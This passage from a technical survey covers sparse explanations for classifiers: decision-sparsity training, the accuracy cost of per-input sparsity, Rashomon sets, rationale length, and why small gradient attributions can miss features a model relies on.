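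SEV is already low in ordinary models. A neural network that predicts credit risk in Germany from 20 features had an average SEV+ of 1.04 and an average SEV− of 1.58. Features with large attributions are not always the ones that reverse a decision. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, Sun and colleagues moved features to their reference values in order of LIME or SHAP values. They had to move about half of the seven features to reverse a boosted-tree model's decision, although the average SEV− of such a model was 1.13.

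### Training for low SEV

SEV is a count, so training needs a substitute with a slope. To lower SEV−, Sun and colleagues replace each feature of an example with its reference value, one at a time, and penalise the lowest probability this produces. Let $g$ be the predicted probability of class 1, let $x_i^{(j)}$ be example $i$ with feature $j$ taken from the reference, and let $n^+$ be the number of examples that the model assigns to class 1. The loss is

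$$\frac1{n^+}\sum_i\max\Big(\min_j\,g\big(x_i^{(j)}\big),\ \tfrac12\Big).$$

Suppose the three possible replacements give an applicant probabilities of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.7. Her contribution to the loss is the lowest, 0.6, so training lowers the probability for the feature that is closest to reversing her decision. Once that probability falls below 0.5, her SEV− is 1 and her contribution stops changing. The loss for SEV+ does the reverse. It inserts the applicant's values into the reference one at a time and rewards raising the highest resulting probability, up to 0.5. Training uses the ordinary loss for 70 passes through the data, then adds the new terms for another 30. For boosted trees, training changes only the weight of each tree.

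There is also a geometric version for linear models. The distance from the reference to the decision boundary along feature $j$ alone is $|g_{\text{ref}}/\beta_j|$, where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score and $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. Sun and colleagues prove that, for each SEV+ value of 2 or more, the volume of the region with that value is proportional to the product of these distances, so they minimise the logarithm of the product.

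A model can reduce this product without becoming simpler by moving $g_{\text{ref}}$ close to zero. The reference is then almost high risk, and nearly any unfavourable value is enough to change its predicted class. The loss includes a term that keeps the reference in the other class, but its usual setting has no effect until the reference's probability exceeds 0.45. Sun and colleagues report that the share of people in each predicted class stayed similar. Comparing the reference's probability before and after training would be a more direct check.

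The next table gives the average SEV− before and after training with the SEV− loss, followed by test accuracy. The linear model is a logistic regression with a squared penalty on its weights.

| Dataset | Linear model | Neural network | Boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 1.18 → 1.03; 85% → 84% | 1.21 → 1.03; 86% → 85% | 1.21 → 1.00; 87% → 85% |
| COMPAS | 1.25 → 1.05; 68% → 65% | 1.53 → 1.24; 68% → 68% | 1.13 → 1.01; 68% → 66% |
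| MIMIC-III | 1.16 → 1.06; 89% → 89% | 1.21 → 1.02; 90% → 89% | 1.19 → 1.02; 90% → 89% |
| German Credit | 1.75 → 1.04; 73% → 75% | 1.58 → 1.18; 76% → 76% | 1.50 → 1.17; 74% → 74% |
| FICO (home loans) | 2.76 → 1.14; 71% → 68% | 2.83 → 1.52; 72% → 67% | 3.58 → 1.84; 73% → 69% |
| Diabetes | 1.53 → 1.00; 62% → 56% | – | – |

The training lowers SEV− in every case, but most models had little room for improvement on four of the datasets. The largest reductions, on FICO, came with a loss of 3 to 5 points of accuracy, and the linear model for diabetes lost 6 points. The claim that SEV falls "without sacrificing accuracy" therefore holds on German Credit and roughly on Adult and MIMIC-III, but not on FICO or Diabetes. The last row omits figures for the other two diabetes models because those in the paper are identical to the ones for FICO.

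The SEV+ loss worked well on Adult, where it lowered the neural network's average SEV+ from 2.97 to 1.01 and its accuracy by 2 points. It helped less on MIMIC-III, where the averages stayed between 2.3 and 3.6. On the other datasets, SEV+ was already below 1.3. A low SEV doesn't require global sparsity. On Adult, a lasso model with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95, while a linear model trained with the SEV+ loss reached 1.00 with no zero coefficients.

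An explanation can be short but useless to the person if it depends on something they can't change, such as their age. Sun and colleagues therefore define a restricted version of SEV− that leaves out such features. On COMPAS, with age and sex excluded, for 34% of the linear model's decisions no combination of the remaining features could reverse the outcome. Training with a restricted version of the loss reduced this share to 3%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

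### What a different reference changes

Suppose a linear model gives an applicant a score of 1.2, where a score above zero means refusal. She differs from the reference in three features, and each accounts for a third of the difference between their scores.

| Score of the reference | Contribution of each column | SEV+ | SEV− |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| −1.8 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
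| −3.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

The applicant and the model are the same in each row. A reference further from the decision boundary makes refusals easier to reverse but harder to produce. The results on real data follow this pattern. The boosted trees for MIMIC-III had an average SEV+ of 5.26 and an average SEV− of 1.19. This is probably because most patients survive, so a typical patient is far from a prediction of death. On FICO, the average SEV+ was 1.00 and the average SEV− was 3.58.

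Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, tested this on FICO. Moving the reference closer to the boundary raised the average SEV− of a logistic regression from 2.76 to 4.95. They also point out that an average reference can lead to absurd advice, such as that a 21-year-old with three years of credit history would have needed fifteen, which would mean starting at age six. They therefore propose three other kinds of reference, which give the following explanations for one FICO applicant.

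| Reference | Changes that reverse the decision | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the opposite class | Risk score 69 → 72.65; satisfactory accounts 10 → 21.47; revolving debt 117 → 22.39 | 3 |
| Centre of the nearest cluster | Risk score 69 → 81; satisfactory accounts 10 → 26; revolving debt 117 → 12 | 3 |
| Flexible | Risk score 69 → 78; revolving debt 117 → 9 | 2 |
| Leaf of a decision tree | Accounts never overdue 90% → 100% | 1 |

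The cluster version divides the opposite class into groups and compares each person with the nearest group's centre. This makes the changes more realistic but not always fewer. For the logistic regression on Adult, the average SEV− rose from 1.18 to 1.34, but the typical largest change to any one feature fell from 22.6 standard deviations to 2.9. On FICO, the average SEV− fell from 2.76 to 2.21.

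A flexible reference replaces each feature's original reference value with whichever value within 5, 10 or 20 percentile points gives the lowest predicted probability of the person's current class. In the table, it has a better risk score and less debt than the average reference, so two changes are enough instead of three. For a neural network on COMPAS, the average SEV− was 1.35 with the average reference, 1.30 with cluster centres and 1.20 with flexible cluster centres. In the last case, the reference has moved further from the boundary, but the model is no simpler. By the arithmetic above, this move should also tend to raise SEV+.

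The version for decision trees counts the fewest features that have to change to reach a leaf with the opposite decision. Sun, Wang and Rudin searched all the small trees that are about as accurate as the best one and found some with an average of exactly 1.00. That number isn't comparable with the averages above, because each person's reference is whichever opposite-decision leaf requires the fewest changes.

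## When does sparsity for each input cost accuracy?

A sparsity penalty pushes a classifier to use few features on every input, which tends to reduce accuracy on inputs it can get right only by adding up many weak signals. For other inputs, one or two features are enough, and the penalty may improve accuracy by keeping the network from learning accidental patterns. The net effect depends mainly on how widely the information about the label is spread over the features and on the number of training examples.

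### Weak signals and strong ones

Suppose a label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of 100 features equals $0.2y$ plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The best classifier that uses a fixed set of $k$ features adds them up and predicts the sign of the sum. The sum has a mean of $0.2ky$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt k$, so the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2k}{\sqrt k}\right)=\Phi\big(0.2\sqrt k\big),$$

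where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature gives 58%, 25 give 84% and all 100 give 98%. No cleverer choice of 25 exists, because all the features are equally informative. The posts about atheism and Christianity, on which the Neural LASSO lost so much AUC, probably resemble this task.

Now suppose that the data fall into regions and that the classifier knows which region an input belongs to. In each region, a different feature equals $2y$ plus noise, and the other 99 are pure noise. A classifier that uses one feature per input can then reach an accuracy of $\Phi(2)$, or about 98%. The multiplexer and the synthetic data of *The Neural LASSO* have this structure.

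The two tasks are equally hard for a classifier that uses all 100 features. Suppose it has only ten training examples (ten per region in the second task) and weights each feature by the average of $y\,x_i$ over those examples. Each weight then has a random error of about 0.32, which lowers the accuracy from 98% to about 85% in both tasks.

| Classifier | 100 weak features | One strong feature per region |
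| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature | at most 58% | 98% |
| All features, unlimited examples | 98% | 98% |
| All features, ten examples | 85% | 85% |

With ten examples, a limit of one feature lowers accuracy by at least 27 points in the first task and raises it by 13 in the second. As the number of examples grows, the gain disappears but the loss remains.

The count also depends on how the input is described. If the 100 weak features were replaced with their sum, a single feature would give 98% accuracy. *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (2025) describes network traffic either by 36 summary statistics or by 2,667 values taken from the raw bits of each packet. Each raw value carries little information, so a small subset of them holds less than an equally small subset of the statistics. Keeping only a few features often greatly reduced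 accuracy.

The 58% figure assumes that the classifier uses the same feature every time. A classifier that looks at all 100 weak features and uses only the one with the largest magnitude is right about 75% of the time, because an extreme value is stronger evidence than a typical one. Adding up the 25 largest gives about 95% accuracy, and a classifier using fixed features would need about 70 of them to match that. Even with weak signals, per-input sparsity reduces accuracy much less than global sparsity does.

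But a selector trained for accuracy can go further, misleadingly, by adding up all 100 features and revealing only one whose sign matches the total. A predictor that uses the sign of that one value is right 98% of the time. The random masks of Jethani and colleagues wouldn't prevent this, because the revealed value is real evidence for the label, even though the selector has hidden the evidence against it.

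### The statistical price of a constraint

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the general case. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and $\mathcal H_I$ the subset that someone considers interpretable. Training picks the classifier $\hat h$ with the fewest errors on the training data. Its error rate on new data, $R(\hat h)$, has two parts:

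$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

Restricting the choice to $\mathcal H_I$ can't lower the approximation error, because the best member of a subset can't beat the best member of the whole set. It can lower the estimation error, because fewer classifiers fit the training data by chance. Accuracy may therefore fall, rise or stay the same. In the example with regions, the limit of one feature leaves the approximation error at 2% and removes an estimation error of about 13 points. With weak signals, the same limit raises the approximation error from 2% to 42%.

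When there are far more examples than the larger set needs, the estimation error is small with or without the constraint. The constraint can then reduce that error very little, so almost nothing offsets any rise in the approximation error. This fits the mortality experiment, where sparsity helped networks that had only 100 training patients.

A constraint can also make training harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules that join three lists of conditions with "or", such as "A and B, or C and not D, or E". Even when a rule of this form is exactly right, no efficient algorithm can always find a good one, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. An efficient algorithm does exist if the learner may instead output a much longer formula that represents the same rule. Sparse networks can also be hard to train. Yoshikawa and Iwata found that training often failed when $K$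 was small. A loss of accuracy in an experiment may therefore come from the training method, even if an accurate sparse classifier exists.

### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the loss of accuracy is usually close to zero for tabular data with noisy outcomes. She calls outcomes noisy when the features don't determine the label, as when two loan applicants with identical records differ in whether they repay. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

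The argument rests on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best:

$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

If many models are nearly as good as the best one, at least one of them is probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove a version of this for a simple class of models inside a complex one. If the simple class contains even one model that is nearly as good as the best complex model, then training within the simple class gives a loss close to the best that the complex class can achieve.

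Semenova, Rudin and Parr also calculate how likely this is if the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. With 100,000 complex models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best, 526 simple ones are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. They acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample, so they give another condition, which is that every complex model has a simple one close to it and the loss changes smoothly between them.

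The weak-signals task doesn't meet that condition. There are about 75 million ways to drop 5 of the 100 features, and each leaves a classifier within 0.3 points of the best. But every classifier with 25 fixed features is 14 points worse. Many good models can thus exist without any of them being sparse. (These 75 million are still a tiny share of all possible subsets, and the theory depends on the share.)

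Label noise helps simple models by making differences in accuracy smaller and harder to measure. If two models have error rates of 10% and 14%, flipping 20% of the labels at random raises the rates to 26% and 28.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. Each example's loss also varies more, so measuring even the original gap would take more data. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how noise makes complex models generalise worse, which leads analysts who notice this in validation to switch to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one. When they added label noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees. On 19 datasets, simpler classes had larger shares of near-best models.

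Rudin accepts that images and language are different, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and complex networks do much better on such tasks. Most of the results so far fit this division, since gradient penalties lowered accuracy more on newsgroup posts and photographs than on the census and hospital tables. The home-loan data are an exception, because they are noisy and training for a low SEV− still lowered accuracy. But that training makes decisions easier to reverse, which is not the same as making the model use few features.

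The two positions are compatible. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) notes that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The disagreement is about how often that happens, which seems to depend on the type of data.

### Do results about simple models apply to single predictions?

Rudin and her co-authors study models that are simple as a whole, and Dziugaite and colleagues explicitly leave out interpretability judged one prediction at a time. Part of the theory carries over anyway. A model that uses the same $k$ features for everyone also uses at most $k$ features for each input. If $\mathcal G_k$ is the set of globally sparse models and $\mathcal P_k$ the set of per-input sparse ones, then

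$$\mathcal G_k\subseteq\mathcal P_k\subseteq\mathcal H,$$

and the approximation error of $\mathcal P_k$ lies between those of the other two. So if a model with five columns predicts loan defaults as well as any network, a limit of five columns per applicant doesn't have to cost anything either. The reverse isn't true. A dataset on which global sparsity is expensive may allow cheap per-input sparsity, as in the example with regions.

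The reduction in estimation error carries over less well, because $\mathcal P_k$ is the larger set and a network in it has to learn which features matter for which inputs, in addition to their effects. The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues also doesn't directly cover the usual penalties, because it requires that the set of interpretable classifiers not depend on the training data, and these penalties measure sparsity on the training examples. Measuring sparsity on a separate set of inputs would meet this requirement.

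### Accuracy and the length of rationales

In text, we can measure how sparsity affects accuracy directly by varying how many sentences a selector passes on. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, trained one BERT network to select sentences and another to predict from them. The table gives the F1 score with the full text, with the selected sentences, and with the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence. In the last case, the marked sentences were the only input during both training and prediction.

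| Task | Share selected | Full text | Selected sentences | Human-marked sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

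Selecting only part of the input lowered scores by 0.4 to 7 points. On FEVER, Paranjape and colleagues also varied the share of sentences kept in the rationale. Longer rationales gave better scores but matched the human annotations less closely.

A few well-chosen sentences beat the full text on every task in the last column, which suggests that shortness itself isn't the main problem. Some of that advantage may arise because annotators who know the answer can mark only the sentences that support it, so their choice gives the answer away. A better test is the selector that learned from human markings on a quarter of the training examples but chose sentences in new texts without them. It scored 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, within a point of the full text, so most of the loss on those two tasks came from choosing the wrong sentences. On film reviews the score rose only to 85.4, so either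 the selector still chose badly or the rest of the review contained useful evidence.

Paranjape and colleagues also report that selectors trained without a sparsity term did worse than their method on every task, and suggest that sparsity acts as regularisation. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they seem to have cut every model's selection to the same share of sentences at test time. The network trained without a sparsity term therefore had to predict from much shorter texts than in training.

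More recent papers on rationales often fix the length of the rationale in advance. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) includes a target share of the text in its loss. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) adjusts its models to select about 15% of the text, because people had marked 10 to 20%. Using the same length makes methods comparable, but testing only one length doesn't show how much accuracy a slightly longer rationale would recover.

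### Redundant features

When features overlap, a short explanation may not reduce accuracy in ordinary evaluations but still make the model fragile. Suppose two laboratory tests measure almost the same thing. Model A gives the first test a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0, while model B gives each a weight of 1. Their predictions are nearly identical, and the L1 norm of the gradient is 2 for both, but A's explanation includes only one test while B's includes two.

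If the first result is missing and the software fills in the average, which is zero for a standardised column, model A's score is zero and its prediction is no better than a guess. Model B's score halves but keeps its sign, so its decision stays the same. Suppose both models are 98% accurate with complete records, and the first result is missing for one patient in ten. Model A's accuracy drops to 93%, while model B's stays at 98%. A corrupted value also affects model B less, because an error of 0.5 in the first test moves A's score by 1 and B's by only 0.5. These differences would not show up on a test set with complete, correct records.

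A per-input method could in principle use the second test whenever the first is missing. But *Dynamic Feature Selection from Variable Feature Sets Using Features of Features* (2025) notes that many methods for choosing features one input at a time assume that the same features are always available. It proposes giving the network a description of each feature, so that the network can work with whichever features are present. Hiding random features during training is simpler, but it favours model B and so makes explanations longer.

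Redundancy also means that several short explanations may be equally good. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) compares methods that acquire features one by one for each input. On Metabric, a breast cancer dataset with very many features, some pairs of methods with the same budget chose almost entirely different features. On a diabetes dataset, two of the methods never selected the feature that was selected most often overall. The paper suggests that different features may carry the same information. If so, features left out of a short explanation may still be informative.

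### A budget that varies between inputs

Letting difficult inputs use more features can reduce the conflict between sparsity and accuracy. In the weak-signals task, a classifier that reads features one at a time and stops as soon as one label's probability reaches 97.7% would be right as often as a classifier that always reads 100 features, but would use fewer than 50 on average. Some inputs need more than 100, so this works only if more are available.

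In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) apply a similar rule to images. Their method, P2P, divides each image into regions of similar pixels, and a selector chooses which regions to pass to the classifier. During training, each image gets a random limit $\tau$ between 5% and 100% of its pixels, which the selector receives as an input. The penalty is $-\log(1-\bar p)$ when $\bar p$, the expected share of pixels that the selector keeps, exceeds $\tau$, and zero otherwise.

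For a new image, P2P starts with a low limit and raises it in steps until the classifier gives some class a probability of at least $\delta$, a threshold set by the user. The rule doesn't specify which class. If the class had to be one chosen from the full image, the prediction would depend on more than the visible regions.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt report that P2P matches the accuracy of ordinary networks. But its stopping rule relies on the classifier's probabilities, so an overconfident classifier stops too early. Like other selectors trained together with their classifier, P2P's selector could also encode the answer in its choice of regions.

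### Setting the budget instead of the price

With an ordinary penalty, the user sets a price per feature, $\lambda$, and finds out after training how many features the network uses. The alternative is to set the number directly. Let $L(\theta)$ be the prediction loss, $C(\theta)$ the average number of features per input and $b$ the budget. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le b$$

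by alternating two steps. The first adjusts the weights to lower $L+\lambda(C-b)$. The second updates the price, or multiplier, with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-b)\big).$$

If the budget is 10 features, the network currently uses 14 on average and $\eta$ is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.04. It keeps rising until the average falls to 10, and decreases if the average goes below 10. Bastings, Aziz and Titov use a learned multiplier like this to reach their target share of words. $C$ should be something like the expected number of open gates rather than the L1 norm of the gradient, because making the function flatter also lowers that norm.

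Because the budget applies to the average across inputs, a difficult input can still use more than 10 features. The penalty per feature, $\lambda$, is the same for all inputs, so a feature is worth using wherever it lowers the expected loss by more than $\lambda$. The shared limit of the contextual lasso works similarly.

A simpler approach keeps the price fixed but charges only for features above the budget. Paranjape and colleagues tested this and found that the selectors often ended up far below it, with 4% of sentences on BoolQ instead of 20%, and 11% on MultiRC instead of 25%. Their own penalty also discourages selecting too little. If $p_j$ is the probability of keeping sentence $j$ and $\pi$ is the target share, the penalty is

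$$\sum_j\Big[p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{\pi}+(1-p_j)\ln\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi}\Big].$$

With $\pi=0.2$, the penalty for a sentence is zero if the selector keeps it with probability $p_j=0.2$, 0.22 if it never keeps it and 1.61 if it always does. This penalty brought the shares to 22% and 26%, and the scores were higher too. When making predictions, however, the method always keeps the top fraction $\pi$ of the sentences, whether the text is easy or difficult.

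### Counting groups of features

Another option is to penalize groups of features. The grouped version of *The Contextual Lasso* limits the average over inputs of $\sum_k\|\beta_k\|_2$, where $\beta_k$ contains the coefficients of the features in group $k$. This keeps or drops whole groups, but favours spreading the weight within a group. If the two laboratory tests form a group, model A's coefficients $(2,0)$ have a length of 2 and model B's $(1,1)$ have a length of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for model B, which is more robust, and the explanation still includes only one group.

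Groups help with weak signals too. If 25 of the weak features are answers to the same questionnaire, a classifier that uses the questionnaire as one group can reach 84% accuracy instead of 58%. The explanation is only useful if the group means something to the reader. Vandenhirtz and Vogt show that single pixels in an image don't meet this condition. An evenly spaced mask can hide 80% of the pixels with little effect on accuracy, but the picture remains recognisable, so the mask doesn't explain the prediction.

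### Choosing from the whole curve

Training at many values of $\lambda$ shows how much each additional feature improves accuracy. Initializing each model from the previous one takes less compute, but researchers disagree about whether to start with sparse or dense models. *The Contextual Lasso* goes from sparse to dense and reports better training as a result, whereas Lemhadri and colleagues got better results with LassoNet by going from dense to sparse.

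Some of the accuracy loss along such a curve may come from the L1 norm shrinking the coefficients of the remaining features, rather than from the missing features. *The Contextual Lasso* proposes correcting for this by refitting the model on the selected features without a penalty, then mixing the new coefficients with the original ones. Shrinkage tends to help when data are few or noisy and to hurt otherwise, so the best mixture depends on the dataset.

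The curve doesn't always have an obvious stopping point. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that the training error of decision trees falls as depth increases and then levels off, and they recommend a depth near the bend. The weak signals produce no bend, because each feature adds only slightly less accuracy than the one before.

*ESSI* (2026), which looks for internal features of image models that indicate a given concept, has an explicit rule of taking the smallest number of features that reaches 95% of the accuracy with all features. For the weak signals, the rule requires an accuracy of 92.8%, which takes 54 fixed features. The rule is lenient when the full model is poor. If a model that chooses between two equally common classes is 60% accurate, the rule accepts 57%, which loses 3 of the model's 10 points over guessing. Applying the 95% to the gain over guessing would require 59.5%.

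## Does a small attribution show that a feature is not used?

A small attribution doesn't show that a classifier ignores a feature. The gradient at an input measures only the effect of tiny changes, so a larger change to a feature with a small gradient may still reverse the prediction. Attributions that use a baseline can also be zero for a feature whose removal would reduce the output to zero. Training for sparse attributions can make this worse, because it rewards a network for depending on features in ways that the attribution doesn't measure.

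### Flat at the data and steep in between

Suppose a column $x$ is always 0 or 1, such as whether a loan applicant has a credit history. A network passes it through one hidden unit:

$$h=\sigma\big(50(x-0.5)\big),\qquad z=4h-2,\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The column decides the outcome, because the logit $z$ is −2 for an applicant without a credit history and 2 for an applicant with one, which raises the probability of approval from 0.12 to 0.88. But the gradient, $200\,h(1-h)$, is about $3\times10^{-9}$ at both values because the hidden unit is saturated there. The gradient reaches 50 at $x=0.5$, but no applicant has that value.

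The straight line $z=4x-2$ makes the same predictions with a gradient of 4. The Neural LASSO's two-class penalty, $|p-\frac12|\,\|\nabla z\|_1$, is 1.52 per applicant for the line and about $10^{-9}$ for the steep version. A network can move gradually from the line to the steep version. If we replace the 50 with a steepness $k$ and adjust the output weights so that the logit still goes from −2 to 2, the gradient at the data is $2k/\sinh(k/2)$, which falls steadily as $k$ grows.

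| Steepness $k$ | Gradient at $x=0$ and $x=1$ | Gradient at $x=0.5$ | Change in logit from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 (a straight line) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 5.9 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 10.1 | 4 |
| 50 | $3\times10^{-9}$ | 50 | 4 |

Every increase in steepness lowers the gradient penalty without changing the cross-entropy, so the training objective favors steep changes in the gaps between data points.

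A network has more room to fit a steep stretch between data points when a feature is always 0 or 1 than when it takes thousands of different values, as applicants' incomes do. Weight decay should also limit the effect, since a steep unit needs large weights. But Ross and colleagues never combined weight decay with the gradient penalty, and two of their datasets consist largely of categories or of words that are present or absent. They measured both the gradients and the AUC at data points, where the line and the steep unit predict equally well, so their results can't show how often their networks used steep stretches between those points.

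### Features that back each other up

Changing a feature by a realistic amount would expose the steep unit, but even this can miss a feature that matters. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example

$$y=1-\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2).$$

At $x=(1,1)$ the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Setting only one feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. For example, suppose a bank requires either a guarantor or collateral. If an applicant has both, changing only one of these features does not affect the approval, even though the approval depends entirely on the two.

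The same problem occurs with more features in a lopsided majority vote. If 70 of 101 voters say yes, changing any one vote doesn't change the result, but changing 20 yes votes to no reverses it. A network that computes the majority with a steep step has a gradient close to zero for every vote on this input, so it satisfies a gradient penalty even though it depends on all the votes.

The effective number of features would still be 101 here, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the gradients, which are all equally small. But if the network also responds weakly to one unrelated feature, that feature has by far the largest gradient, and the effective number drops to 1.

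### Features that decide which other features matter

In the synthetic data on which the Neural LASSO reached two effective features, six indicator columns determine which two of the 49 features the network has to multiply. One indicator is about 10 and the other five are near 0. Moving an indicator from 10 to 10.1 doesn't change which features are multiplied, so for an ideal classifier the gradient with respect to all six indicators is zero. A gradient explanation therefore includes the two multiplied features but leaves out the indicators that determined the choice.

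We can calculate the effect of this omission by keeping the two named features of one example and taking the other 47 from another example. The second example comes from the same region one time in six, and the label then stays the same. Otherwise a different pair usually determines the label, and the new label matches the original half the time. Keeping the two features therefore preserves the label in only $\frac16+\frac56\cdot\frac12$, or about 58%, of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping the six indicators as well, for a total of eight features, raises this to 100%.

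This is an inference from how Ross and colleagues built the data, since they don't report gradients for the indicators separately. It assumes the network learned the right rule, which an AUC of 0.994 makes likely. The gap between 0 and 10 is also wide enough for the network to switch between regions without a noticeable gradient at any data point.

Networks that write a linear formula for each input can have the same problem. If the prediction is $f(x)=\sum_k x_k\beta_k(x)$, the product rule gives

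$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\beta_j(x)+\sum_k x_k\frac{\partial\beta_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

The explanation shows only the first term, the coefficient. A feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction through the second term, by changing the coefficients of other features. *The Contextual Lasso* criticises earlier methods of this kind as hard to interpret because the same features both have coefficients and affect the coefficients of others.

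The paper's own solution, separating contextual from explanatory features, makes the dependence visible but doesn't remove it. In the energy model, the average of 2.8 features excludes seven contextual inputs derived from the date and time. In the Parkinson's model, one voice measurement has no effect on the prediction for 70-year-old women but does at 75 and 80. Age therefore determines whether the measurement affects the prediction, but it isn't included in the average of 1.6 voice measurements that the model selects. The paper advises making a feature explanatory if someone needs to interpret its exact effect, and contextual if its effect is of secondary interest. A lender who had to justify using age would therefore want it to be an explanatory feature.

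Selectors also read features that they don't pass on, even when their choice of features doesn't encode the answer. For all these methods, an accurate count of the features used would include those that determine the selection.

### Logits can hide a feature

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to the logits of all classes doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because $g(x)$ cancels in the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this also adds $\nabla g$, which can be anything, to the gradient of each logit.

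Suppose a classifier has two classes with the logits $(3x,\,0)$. The gradient of the first logit is 3. Subtracting $3x$ from both logits gives $(0,\,-3x)$. This doesn't change the class probabilities, but the gradient of the first logit is now zero. A penalty on the gradient of a single logit could therefore remove a feature from the explanation without affecting the predictions.

The Neural LASSO avoids this loophole because it penalises the gradient of the log probabilities, which for $K$ classes is $\sum_k(p_k-\frac1K)\nabla z_k$. Adding $\nabla g$ to every $\nabla z_k$ changes the sum by $\nabla g\sum_k(p_k-\frac1K)$, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

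Gradients of probabilities or of the loss aren't safe in every respect. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, fast wave to the loss, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but its gradient by up to $m\epsilon$ for each feature. The same device can hide a feature. Pixels usually have 256 possible values, spaced $1/255$ apart. The function

$$x-\frac{\sin(510\pi x)}{510\pi}$$

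differs from $x$ by less than 0.001, but its slope is zero at every one of the 256 values. A network that applied it to each pixel first would have a gradient of zero for every possible image and still make nearly the same predictions. Ordinary training is very unlikely to find such a function, but someone who wants to mislead can alter a network's attributions while leaving its predictions almost unchanged.

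The same paper reports a more encouraging result for networks trained with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret trained image networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the average colour of the image, then measured accuracy. The penalised network kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one, so it depended less on its low-gradient pixels. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 76.6%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network.

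A penalised network may simply tolerate altered images better, so another test removed pixels from the ordinary network's images, using each network's gradients in turn to choose them. Oddly, the penalised network's gradients were again the better guide to which pixels could be removed, even though the ordinary network was the one being tested. This suggests that the penalised gradients identify pixels that matter little for the task, which isn't quite the same as identifying pixels that a particular network ignores.

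### Do large gradients mark the informative pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. They ranked the pixels of each image by a trained network's gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top $k$% of pixels and one with only the bottom $k$%. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy with the bottom pixels from the accuracy with the top pixels. A positive difference means that the pixels with large gradients are more informative, and a random ranking gives a difference of zero on average.

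For ordinary residual networks (a standard deep design for images) on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. The gradients of small fully connected networks ranked pixels better on photographs of house numbers, but no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was generally positive on all four datasets, and it grew with the size of the alterations used in training. The retrained networks could also have learned from the positions of the visible pixels, so these results are not conclusive evidence of what the original networks used.

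Shah and colleagues therefore built images in which they knew which part mattered. Each image has two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and one with a meaningless pattern. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction. Yet the ordinary networks had large gradients in both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients were large there and small in the bottom block. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients also highlight places where the evidence appears in other images, and call this feature leakage.

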